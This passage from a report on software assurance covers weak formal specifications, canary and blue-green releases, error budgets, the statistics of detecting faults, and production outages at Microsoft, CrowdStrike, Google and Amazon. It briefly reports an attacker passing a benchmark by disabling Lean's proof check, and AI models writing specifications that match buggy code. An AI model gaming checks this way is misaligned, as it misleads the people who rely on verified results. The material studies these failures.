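| Formal specification | Does the buggy checkout meet it? |
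|---|---|
| The total is never negative | Yes |
| Shipping is free if the goods cost $50 or more before the discount, and $5 otherwise | Yes |
| Shipping is free if the customer pays $50 or more for the goods, and $5 otherwise | No |

The first specification is true but too weak to exclude the bug, and the second contains the bug. A proof checker would correctly accept the faulty checkout code under either specification, because the code satisfies both.

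Vempaty and colleagues give an even simpler example. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its formal specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 provably meets that specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Vempaty and colleagues then looked for weak proofs in practice by rebuilding a published 2025 system that writes Dafny programs and running it with Claude Opus 4.7. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of short tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the checker had confirmed properties such as that the program would eventually finish, but little about whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a rule in a separate specification. This figure may overstate the problem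 because, as they acknowledge, a program can state a meaningful rule without referring to a separate file.

Their own system requires every proof to refer to the separate specification, but hidden tests still rejected 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. In most of these cases, the formal specification probably didn't match the intended task, although a faulty test or faulty tools could produce the same result. Hidden tests are therefore still worth running on code that comes with a proof.

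As with ordinary tests, an AI system that can see faulty code may write a specification to match it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave a model the problem and one program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Wrong programs sometimes passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the error or because it described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than a method in which a model reasoned about the code in ordinary language.

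That comparison shouldn't count against proof in general. The problem is in the specification, which can be much shorter than the code. If someone put the three candidates in the table into plain English, the owner could pick the right one in a minute.

She can also test the specification before anyone proves anything. Vempaty and colleagues describe a check, taken from the benchmark behind the 5.5% figure, that turns a formal specification into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. The owner would ask whether $48.60 is an acceptable total for the $54 basket. The first two specifications in the table accept this wrong total, so she would know that neither is adequate. The check catches only mistakes that her examples expose, so although the proof covers every basket, the evidence for the specification comes from a sample.

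### Faults in verified systems

Specialists make these mistakes too. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found bugs in distributed systems, which run across many computers, even though they had formal proofs. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) attributes those bugs to the formal specifications and proofs, not to the protocols, the rules the computers follow to coordinate.

The protocol itself can also be wrong if no machine has checked the proof. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) gives the example of EPaxos, which keeps copies of data consistent. Its designers published it with a formal specification and a safety proof done by hand, but a safety bug was found several years later. Proof checkers are meant to catch such errors, but the same paper reports that verifying a large protocol can take several months even for people who understand it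 well. If AI systems get better at writing proofs, verification should take less time.

Attackers can also game a proof checker. One of the three tasks that Rajan's attacker passed without solving required a Lean proof. The attacker defined a new command that switched off Lean's central check, and the benchmark's grader accepted the result. A team that accepts AI-written proofs has to run the checker itself, in an environment the agent can't change.

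Other faults arise outside what the proof covers. In Vempaty and colleagues' experiment, 209 of 9,731 verified programs failed when a tool tried to translate them from Dafny into Python, the language they were supposed to run in. At the shop, a proof about the checkout would have to assume that the payment company charges a card once for each request. If the company's system repeats a request after a slow connection, the customer pays twice even though the proof is still valid.

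## How canary releases and blue-green deployments decide

The shop may not discover that its payment company repeats slow requests until real customers place orders. In a canary release, the team looks for such problems by comparing a small group of customers on the new version with a control group on the old one.

### One stage of a canary release

The team first chooses who gets the new version. A random sample gives the fairest comparison. *Canary Release* also describes starting with employees, one region or one brand, and reports that Facebook's first canary went only to its own staff, with all new features switched on. Staff can report problems quickly, but they may not behave like customers, and the shop's employees might never type in SAVE10.

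A router then sends the chosen customers to servers running the new version, and the monitoring system records errors and response times for each group separately. In an example from Google, a new version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point (0.20 × 0.05), which may look like background noise, but separate records show that the canary fails 20% of its requests while the control fails hardly any.

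The two groups also have to be alike in everything except the version. Servers that have run for weeks have stored frequently used data in memory, so they may respond faster than new ones. Kaul and Phillips's *Introducing Kayenta* describes a tool from Google and Netflix that avoids this problem by starting a second set of new servers with the old version. The team compares the canary with these servers and leaves the rest of production unchanged.

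Finally, the team promotes the new version to a larger group, holds it where it is, or rolls it back. The team decides by checking whether its chosen metrics differed between two groups over a certain period. Nobody consults the specification, so if the shipping bug undercharges an order, that order looks the same as a correct one in the usual metrics.

If the owner added the average order total as a metric, she would still need to work out from the shop's rules how far it should fall, because a discount code that works correctly also lowers it.

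### Size, duration and metrics

A larger or longer canary provides more evidence but exposes more customers. Similarly, a canary released at 3 a.m. affects few people but may not reveal performance faults, which, according to Google, typically appear only under heavy load.

Frequent releases leave less time for each canary. Google strongly advises running one at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results and make the state of the system hard to follow. If a company releases once a week, a canary can run for days. If it releases twenty times a day, each canary gets at most 72 minutes. At Anthropic's pace of over 30,000 changes a day, a separate canary for each change would get less than three seconds, so a company has to bundle changes or run many canaries at once. Bundling makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem and to roll back only that change.

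One compromise is to release in several stages. Google suggests starting small and watching for crashes and failed requests, then using a larger group for metrics that are harder to interpret. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a glossary page from the part of the company that sells release tools, says that a 1% stage can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but is too small to detect subtle changes in how people use a product.

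Google also recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a website, failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without users noticing. Each extra metric needs a definition of acceptable behaviour, which someone has to maintain as the service changes.

False alarms are another reason to keep the list of metrics short. Suppose each metric has a 2% chance of looking worse when the new version is harmless, and the team rejects a release if any metric looks worse. With 12 independent metrics, the team would reject 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%, of harmless releases. With 100, it would reject about 87%.

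The period a metric covers matters too. If the canary runs for 30 minutes and the team looks at errors per hour, the figure includes errors from before the canary started.

Teams can compare a metric with a fixed limit or with the control group. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) finds comparisons with the control group more useful for most gradual problems, because daily and weekly changes in traffic affect both groups. These comparisons can fail when the groups share equipment. If the new checkout overloads the shop's database, customers on the old version also wait, and the two groups may look equally slow. Google therefore advises teams to use fixed limits as well.

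### Error budgets

A *service-level objective*, or SLO, is a target for a service's reliability, such as 99.9% of checkout requests succeeding over four weeks. The *error budget* is the amount of failure the target allows. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says the budget is meant to settle the conflict between releasing quickly and keeping a service stable. It argues that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers, because users can't tell 100% availability from 99.999%.

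At 20,000 orders a day, the shop takes 560,000 in four weeks. If each order makes one checkout request, a 99.9% target allows 560 failures in that time. A version that fails 20% of requests would cause 4,000 failures a day if everyone had it, and would reach the 560 limit in under three and a half hours. As a 5% canary, it would cause 200 failures a day and reach the limit in almost three days. If the team notices after an hour, about 167 orders will have failed with the full release, compared with about eight with the canary.

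Error budgets can also determine whether a team may release. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all releases except urgent fixes and security fixes until the service meets its target again. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that this can be too strict, because one major outage could use up a month's budget in a day and block releases for a month. It suggests that teams at least slow down sharply and work on the causes.

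An error budget covers only the failures that the SLO counts. If the shop counts a checkout request as successful whenever the customer gets a receipt, the shipping bug uses none of the budget.

### Automated judgement at Google

Teams that release many times a day can't study every graph by hand. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that was evaluating hundreds of thousands of production changes a day at Google. Each check takes measurements from the canary and the control, applies a statistical test or a rule of thumb, and gives a pass or a fail. A single failed check normally fails the release. In practice, the system needs at least five minutes of data.

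The system tests only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether the service is healthy. If the old checkout already fails 10% of orders, a new one that also fails 10% can pass.

If a team doesn't choose its own statistical tests, the system runs a standard set and uses past releases to decide which failures to ignore. A metric that often jumps during harmless releases soon stops causing failures. But a new version that takes twice as long to give much better results will fail at first, and the team has to retry until the system treats the delay as normal. Davidovič and Beyer warn that the system will also eventually accept a dangerous change if the team keeps retrying it. This resembles an agent revising its code until the tests pass, except that the check gets weaker while the code stays the same.

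### How Spinnaker turns metrics into a score

The open-source release tool Spinnaker uses Kayenta, which Kaul and Phillips describe, to score each canary from 0 to 100. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the default method uses a statistical test, the Mann-Whitney U test, to compare the canary's values with the baseline's for each metric. The metric passes unless the test shows a difference at 98% confidence that is larger than the team allows and in a direction the team cares about.

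The team arranges the metrics in groups. A group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary, scored every hour against two thresholds. The canary fails immediately if any hour scores below 75, and it passes only if the last hour scores at least 95. A score of 90 therefore lets the canary continue after the first hour but fails it after the third.

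Suppose the shop gives error metrics 60% of the weight and speed metrics 40%. All the error metrics pass, but the payment page has become slower.

| Speed metrics | Speed metrics that fail | Speed score | Overall score | Result in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75 | 90 | Fail |
| 10 | 1 | 90 | 96 | Pass |

The payment page is equally slow in both rows. The release now passes only because the team added six speed metrics that the change didn't affect. To prevent this, the team can put an important metric in its own group or mark it as critical, so that a large enough difference sets the whole score to zero.

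A score of 96 also doesn't mean a 96% chance that the release is safe. Davidovič and Beyer left confidence scores out of Google's system, partly to avoid deriving artificial ones from a meaningless rule of thumb.

A metric can also pass because the data are too noisy. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the team allows response times to rise by 20%. They rise by 23%, but the metric still passes because they vary too much for the test to rule out chance. The score may also stay the same if the new version stops reporting one type of error, because the method leaves out a metric with no data by default. It fails the canary for missing data only if at least half of the metrics have none.

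### Checking early and ignoring alarms

Engineers want to check a canary before the planned time is up. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that Netflix's developers did this repeatedly with Kayenta. Kayenta's statistical test limits false alarms only if the team runs it once, because with each extra check, random variation is more likely to look like a fault.

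They replaced it with *sequential tests*, which require stronger evidence so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, no matter how often anyone checks the results. In one canary, the new method took about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in the delay before a video starts. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several devices. The old method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

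Both successes come from a company with enormous traffic. If the shop gives 1% of its customers the new version, that version receives one order about every seven minutes, so no statistical method could find a fault in 65 seconds.

Under Lindon and colleagues' definition, a canary passes when the test shows, at the chosen confidence, that any difference between the groups is smaller than a tolerance the team has set. For response times, a tolerance of one percentage point means that the share of orders slower than any given time, such as five seconds, differs by at most one point. By their formula for a test run only once, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 350,000 orders in each group. A tolerance of ten points takes only about 3,500, but the canary could then pass even if an extra 9% of customers waited more than five seconds.

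When false alarms are frequent, engineers stop investigating them. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents where people ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. At Meta, where every code and configuration change has to pass these checks, KL and colleagues report that better checks cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failures and found that the company had only slightly undercounted false alarms. But the false-positive rate doesn't measure how many bad changes passed, and the paper gives no company-wide figure for that.

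KL and colleagues also found that most teams never changed the default checks, which cover crashes, errors, and processor and memory use. None of these would detect a wrong discount, so if the shop's team also keeps the defaults, the agent's checkout could pass every check while miscalculating discounts.

Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, recommend testing the gate itself by running it on a version known to be good, on one known to be bad, and on two identical copies, which should always pass. If the owner used the checkout with the shipping bug as her known bad version, it would probably pass, and she would learn that her metrics can't detect wrong totals. Davidovich and Chamley also report that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on the services of Waze, the navigation app, by the company's own estimate. That is a substantial benefit, but it leaves most incidents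 to other safeguards.

### Blue-green deployment

In a *blue-green deployment*, the shop keeps two complete environments. One, which Google calls green, serves customers with the old checkout. The team installs the new checkout in the other, called blue, then switches all the traffic to it. If something goes wrong, the team switches the traffic back. This makes rollback simple, but the shop needs twice as many servers.

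A full switch leaves no control group, so the team can only compare the new version with the old version's earlier results. Suppose 2% of payments fail on Sunday with the old version and 3% fail on Monday with the new one. The new version may be worse, or the payment company may have had a problem on Monday. A canary release would run both versions on Monday, so a problem at the payment company would affect both.

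A full switch also exposes all users to any fault at once. If every order fails for ten minutes, the shop loses about 139 orders, compared with about seven in a 5% canary. Google notes that a full switch may reveal a serious fault sooner, but users still suffer until the team switches back.

The shop can turn a blue-green deployment into a canary by sending 5% of traffic to blue and the rest to green, then increasing blue's share as the results come in. It can also use one method after the other. In the Waze pipeline that Davidovich and Chamley describe, the team ran a canary, a person checked the results, and then a blue-green deployment released the new version to everyone.

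Switching traffic doesn't undo changes to stored data. Blue and green may share a database, and so may a canary and its control. Suppose the new checkout records discounts in a field that the old one doesn't read. A customer uses SAVE10 to buy $40 of goods for $36, and the team then rolls back. If she returns the goods, the old version may refund $40. *Canary Release* recommends making the database support both versions during the rollout. Here, the team would have to teach the old version to read the new field before releasing the new checkout.

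### Feature flags and copied traffic

A *feature flag* is a switch that turns a feature on or off for particular users while the software runs. The shop can install the discount code on every server with the flag off, then turn it on for 1% of customers. In Spotify's procedure, the team watches that group for a few hours to a day, then moves to 10%, 50% and 100% if the metrics stay within their limits. Spotify's tool also checks that the groups are the right size. If a flag meant for 1% of customers reaches only 0.6%, the tool is assigning customers incorrectly, and the comparison may be misleading.

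Turning off a flag is quicker than reinstalling old software, but it leaves the same problem with stored data. The order with the $36 payment is still in the database, and the code that runs with the flag off has to handle it correctly.

The shop can also test the new version without showing its results to customers. It sends each request to both versions, returns the old version's response to the customer and discards the new one's. Google calls this *traffic teeing*. The team can compare the two responses before discarding the new one. This is the differential testing described earlier, using live orders, and it has the same limit. The old checkout can't show whether the new total for an order with SAVE10 is right.

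Copying requests works best when they only read information. A checkout also changes data, so if both versions reach the real payment company, the customer may pay twice. A simulated payment service avoids that, but then the team hasn't tested the real connection, where repeated charges might occur.

The comparison can also show a difference when both versions work correctly, because each account can use a code only once. Suppose a customer enters SAVE10 during a later upgrade, when both versions accept discount codes and share a database. The live version records the code as used, and the copy then refuses it. If the copy runs first, the customer loses her discount. Separate databases would prevent both problems, but the team would then have to keep their contents the same.

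Meta tests some releases with copied traffic at an early stage. KL and colleagues call this an inexpensive way to find obvious defects, but say it can't fully reproduce the scale, hardware and load of the live service. A version that passes still goes to a small part of production before the rest.

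## Which faults a staged rollout misses

A canary can stop a bad release only if the fault occurs during the canary and visibly changes something the team measures. Many faults don't meet both conditions, and the simplest reason is that they are rare.

### Rare faults

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests an hour and sends 5% of them, or 50,000, to the canary. The new version has a fault that strikes one request in 100,000 at random, so the canary should run into it about once every two hours. The chance that it doesn't occur at all in the first hour is

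(1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

If the fault is easy to recognise, perhaps because it produces a new error message, one occurrence is enough to detect it. The fault has a 95% chance of occurring within the canary's first 300,000 requests or so, which take about six hours, and many teams can wait that long.

Detection takes far longer if the fault looks like any other failed request. Suppose 0.1% of requests fail anyway, because phones lose signal and connections drop. Out of every 100,000 requests, an average of 100 fail on the old version and 101 on the new one. The team has to detect that one extra failure in counts that vary by chance.

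Let n be the number of requests the canary handles. The control handles 19n, because it gets the other 95% of the traffic. With a background failure rate of p = 0.001, the measured difference between the two groups varies by chance with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/(19n))).

The team then makes two choices:

- **False alarms.** In a one-sided 5% test, the team raises the alarm if the canary's failure rate is more than 1.645 SE above the control's. A harmless version would cross that line 5% of the time.
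- **Power**, the chance of catching a real fault. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 SE above the line.

The true difference, d = 0.00001, therefore has to equal 2.487 SE. Solving for n gives

n = 2.487² × p(1 − p) × (1 + 1/19) / d²

n = 6.185 × 0.000999 × 1.0526 / 0.0000000001 ≈ 65 million.

At 50,000 requests an hour, that takes 1,300 hours, or 54 days, and the test will still miss the fault one time in five. The numbers of failures in the canary show why it takes so long:

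| Canary has run for | Ordinary failures expected | Typical chance variation | Extra failures from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | ±7 | 0.5 |
| 1 day | 1,200 | ±35 | 12 |
| 54 days | 65,000 | ±255 | 650 |

Because the formula divides by d², the team could detect a fault ten times as common with a hundredth of the requests, in about 13 hours. A bigger canary helps less, because if the new version got half the traffic, the test would still take about ten days, and half the users would get the faulty version.

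A staged rollout is much less likely to catch a rare fault at the shop, which takes 20,000 orders a day. A 1% canary would handle 200 of them, so a fault that strikes one order in 100,000 would turn up there about once in 500 days. After full release, it would turn up about once every five days.

All of this assumes that the fault causes failures at random. Suppose every failure comes from one business customer with an unusual account, who sends one in every 100,000 requests. If the release tool keeps each customer in the same group, and the canary has 5% of customers, there is a 95% chance that it excludes this one. Running the canary for 54 days wouldn't change that, and the team would probably find the fault only at a later, larger stage.

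### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Some faults are common under certain conditions and never occur under others. A *latent defect* is a fault already in production that appears only in conditions the software hasn't run in yet. A latent defect took down email for much of the world on 12 November 2026.

The defect was in Microsoft 365's networking gateway, the servers that handle connections to services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's email system. In July, Microsoft began releasing a fix written specifically for these servers. The fix contained a fault that could cause *lock contention*, in which many tasks stall while waiting for the same shared resource.

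Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but its test labs used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer processor cores, according to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores. The staged rollout took several weeks and revealed no problems, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

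Microsoft put its full report in the admin center that its customers use. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* summarises the three conditions that, according to the report, combined with the defect:

- A routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams, the chat and meetings service, switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online was using.
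- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says the missing capacity would not have caused an outage by itself. If the remaining gateway servers shared the load evenly, each had about 16% more to do (1/0.86 = 1.16), before counting the traffic from Teams.

The servers then ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. As designed, Microsoft's traffic system sent their requests to the servers that still worked, which overloaded those as well. Once North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and the failure spread with it. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the damage, but they also failed, because of what Lamanna called a separate issue.

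Lamanna reported on 16 November that more than 80% of the gateway's servers had become unresponsive in less than two hours. In the final report, four days later, that figure applies only to servers in North America. Lamanna attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report attributes it to routine operations during the deployment of a new version.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* and El Cronista (2026) give the main times from Microsoft's reports:

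| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the shared gateway |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft determines that the problem is missing servers and not a spike in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The active impact ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
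| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

A quick rollback might have saved most of that time, but Lamanna wrote in a post quoted by iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* that Microsoft's usual rollback tools and feature flags couldn't quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Going back one version wouldn't have helped, since by November that version presumably contained the July fix too.

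Engineers had to write an update that restored the old connection code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Some servers that came back early failed again under the backlog of traffic.

Jason Henderson, who runs the division responsible, told staff that no incident in Exchange Online's history had affected customers more than this outage, according to memos seen by Reuters (*Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show*, 2026).

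Microsoft's first public statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026), called the outage a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents", and the final report also ruled out AI tools. The outage is therefore evidence about the limits of staged rollouts, not about AI-written code.

### Why a longer rollout might not have helped

The staged rollout would probably have worked if the same conditions had arisen in July. The 5% of servers with the fix would have stopped responding, servers with the old code would have taken over their traffic, and Microsoft would have seen which version was failing. By November, no servers with the old code were left to compare with or to take over the traffic.

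Such a coincidence was unlikely in July. If these conditions come together about once a year, at a random time, a three-week rollout has only about a 6% chance of including them. Waiting longer helps only slowly. Three months without an outage rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about one outage a month, by the same reasoning that gave 3/n for test orders.

The gateway handled a vast number of requests in those months, but if most of them came under ordinary conditions, they are weak evidence of how it behaves under unusual ones. A better measure of the evidence is how often the gateway had gone through a busy hour with extra traffic and missing servers, and it may never have done so.

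Some faults typically need heavy load to appear, and Google's guidance on canaries gives the example of locking in programs that do many things at once. The guidance also warns that artificial load may not reproduce the way real traffic shifts, so some faults will appear only during events that the load test left out. A team can add a test for each event it thinks of, such as losing 14% of its servers at the busiest hour. It is harder to think of all the combinations, because 20 possible disturbances form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

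### Faults that no metric shows

The Microsoft outage was obvious once it began, but in an earlier one the company's monitoring missed part of the failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reveals Causes of Global MFA Outage* describes a 14-hour failure of the service that asks users for a second proof of identity when they log in. Microsoft had rolled out a code update over four days, and the failure began when traffic rose. Servers behind the login page filled up with unfinished work until they could accept no more requests, "while otherwise appearing healthy in our monitoring", as Microsoft put it.

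A wrong result that looks right can last much longer than a gap that stops people logging in, because people who can't log in will complain. The shop's shipping bug, which undercharged people, is an example. If it had overcharged them, some would have written in, and the owner could have counted complaints from the canary group separately.

A data leak can even improve the metrics. Suppose the new version saves finished web pages to avoid rebuilding them, but mistakenly saves the "your orders" page without recording whose it is. The next customer to open that page sees someone else's name, address and purchases. The request succeeds, and the page arrives faster because the server already had it, so an automated comparison would find no new errors and a better response time. Google's model of the harm a canary can cause covers only availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data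 leaks.

A security hole may leave no trace during the rollout. A checkout that accepts whatever price the customer's browser sends behaves exactly like a secure one until an attacker alters that price, and even then the shop records a successful order. The sample-size formula doesn't help, because it only works for faults that affect a fixed share of requests, and an attacker can wait until after full release.

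The owner can supply the missing oracle by taking orders with a discount code from the canary and recalculating their totals by hand from her rules. The shipping bug affects one in 20 of these orders, so a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong total. A 1% canary handles about 20 discounted orders a day, so collecting the sample takes three days. If she checked orders of every kind, she would need about 600, which would also take three days to collect but would give her ten times as many totals to recalculate. She can take this shortcut because she suspects the discount code. To find the leak, she would have to think of loading the same page as two different customers.

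### Harm that a rollback can't undo

Google describes the cost of a bad release as directly proportional to the traffic exposed to it, so in the same amount of time a 5% canary does a twentieth of the damage. That is a reasonable model for pages that fail to load, since the customer can try again after the rollback. Some actions have effects that outlast the software that took them:

- **Payments.** The shop can refund a customer whom the checkout charged twice, but not the overdraft fee she paid her bank in the meantime, unless someone handles her case separately.
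- **Deletions.** A backup can restore deleted records if somebody notices in time. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and the new version deletes records that customers seldom look at, the last good copy may be gone before anyone asks for one.
- **Messages.** Nobody can reliably recall an email once it has left, whether it contained a wrong price or another customer's address.

A small canary still helps with all of these if it makes fewer mistakes before the team stops it. But its share of the harm may be very different from its share of the traffic. Suppose the shop's nightly job for deleting expired accounts runs on a canary server that serves 1% of shoppers. The job still works through the whole customer database, so if the new version misreads the expiry date, it can delete every account in one night. The owner would do better to limit the job itself, for example to 100 accounts on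 the first night, or to have it mark accounts as deleted and remove them a month later.

Some harm happens outside the computer. After the November outage, Microsoft delivered all of its business customers' queued messages, although some messages to long-inactive personal mailboxes expired. But IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals and other health services in Britain, with some operations cancelled and urgent referrals disrupted, including for cancer. It also cites a rough estimate from a consultancy, the Anderson Economic Group, of about $7 billion in losses, which restoring the email didn't recover.

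### Changes that skip the stages

A staged rollout also misses faults in changes that bypass it. Companies usually stage new code, but they don't always stage the data and settings that the code reads, which can change its behaviour just as much.

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent the files of rules for recognising new attacks to all customers at once. According to its root cause analysis, published in August 2024, a version released that February introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20 values. Tests and early rules accepted any value in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value.

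On 19 July a new rule needed the 21st value. The program tried to read it, but it wasn't there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had a separate program to check rule files before release, but that program was also written for 21 values, so it passed the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction. Someone had to start each of those by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike has since committed to releasing rule files in stages, beginning with a canary.

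Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025, and its incident report shows how a change can go through every stage of a rollout without being tested. On 29 May, Google added a feature to the system that checks whether each customer request is authorised and within its limits. The new code went out region by region, but it would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the rollout. Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields, which Google's databases copied around the world within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks, so the system crashed in every region.

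Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty part within about 40. Recovery in the largest region still took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many servers restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag, and concluded in its report that a flag would have let the team catch the problem in staging.

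Google's rollout showed that the new version did no harm while the new feature was idle. The shop would make the same mistake if it released the code that handles discounts to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, before announcing SAVE10. For the stages to be useful, the team has to make sure that customers in the canary use what has changed.

The release system is also software and can fail. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020) reproduces Microsoft's account of a failure that September in Azure AD, the service that logs people in to Microsoft's products. A latent defect in the deployment system sent an update meant for an internal test group straight to production, where it crashed on startup. For most of the outage, only 17% of login attempts in the Americas succeeded. The same defect had corrupted the records that automatic rollback relied on, so engineers had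 to reverse the update by hand.

Teams sometimes skip stages on purpose because waiting is also dangerous. If attackers already know about a security hole, each day of a careful rollout leaves some customers exposed. After the November outage, Henderson set a goal of deploying urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection, according to IBTimes UK. He acknowledged that Microsoft wasn't yet meeting that standard, and in a separate incident an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach everyone. An hour leaves only minutes for each stage. Even if a canary of the size in the earlier example ran for the whole hour, it would probably show no sign of a fault that affects one request in 100,000.

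### When limiting harm is enough

Engineers who recommend staged rollouts could fairly reply that a canary doesn't have to find every fault, as long as it keeps the damage from a bad release small.

A staged rollout limits the harm from a fault if the team notices the fault before the release reaches everyone. The rollout exposes fewer people during the early stages, but if nobody notices anything, the team promotes the new version and the protection ends. At the shop, the shipping bug costs $500 a day after full release. If the owner discovers it on the thirtieth day, a one-day canary at 1% will have reduced her loss from $15,000 to $14,505, a saving of about 3%.

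| Kind of fault | Does a staged rollout limit the harm? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and visible, such as failed payments | Yes, often to a small fraction |
| Rare, but visible and reversible | Partly, and the rarity itself keeps the harm low |
| Silent, such as wrong totals or leaked data | Only until promotion, unless someone checks the results directly |
| Latent | Not if the conditions first occur after full release |
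| Irreversible | Yes, if the team notices early and the effects stay within the canary |
| In a change that skips the stages | No |

The reply is strongest for frequent, visible faults, which are probably a large part of what goes wrong when a team releases new code. It is also fairly good for rare faults with mild effects. In the service with a million requests an hour, the undetected fault adds ten failures an hour to about 1,000 that happen anyway. Spending 54 days to find the fault would be a waste if each failure is a page that loads on the second try. But if each failure permanently deletes a customer's photographs, 240 customers a day lose theirs, and the team should look for the fault another way before releasing anything.

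A latent fault appears after the rollout is over, so the design of the service has to limit the harm. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to divide the gateway into smaller failure zones and change how Teams traffic moves when something breaks. Such barriers can contain a fault that nobody has found yet. But Microsoft already had barriers in November and didn't learn that they wouldn't hold until it needed them. A team that relies on barriers should therefore also make part of its service fail on purpose and see how far the failure spreads.

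## The record of AI-written code in production

The benchmark audits show that AI-written code can pass its tests and still be wrong, but they don't cover how the code performs in production. To learn whether it fails there more often than human-written code, researchers would have to compare similar changes of both kinds, released through the same checks, and trace each failure to the change that caused it. Much of the public evidence is weaker, consisting of surveys, company-wide totals, and disputed accounts of particular outages.

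### Amazon's outages in March 2026

On 2 March 2026, customers on Amazon's shopping site saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reports that an internal review named Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, as one of the primary contributors. Three days later the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment".

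On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI that didn't yet have established safeguards. Treadwell also wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

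Amazon disputes much of this. In a public statement, the company said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements false. It told Rogelberg, for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

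Some of the conflict comes from wording. If an engineer writes code on an AI tool's advice, the change is AI-assisted but the code isn't AI-written. The periods also differ, since the note described several months and Amazon's statement describes outages from about one week. The accounts of the sign-off are harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon never enforced, or the newspaper or the company may be wrong.

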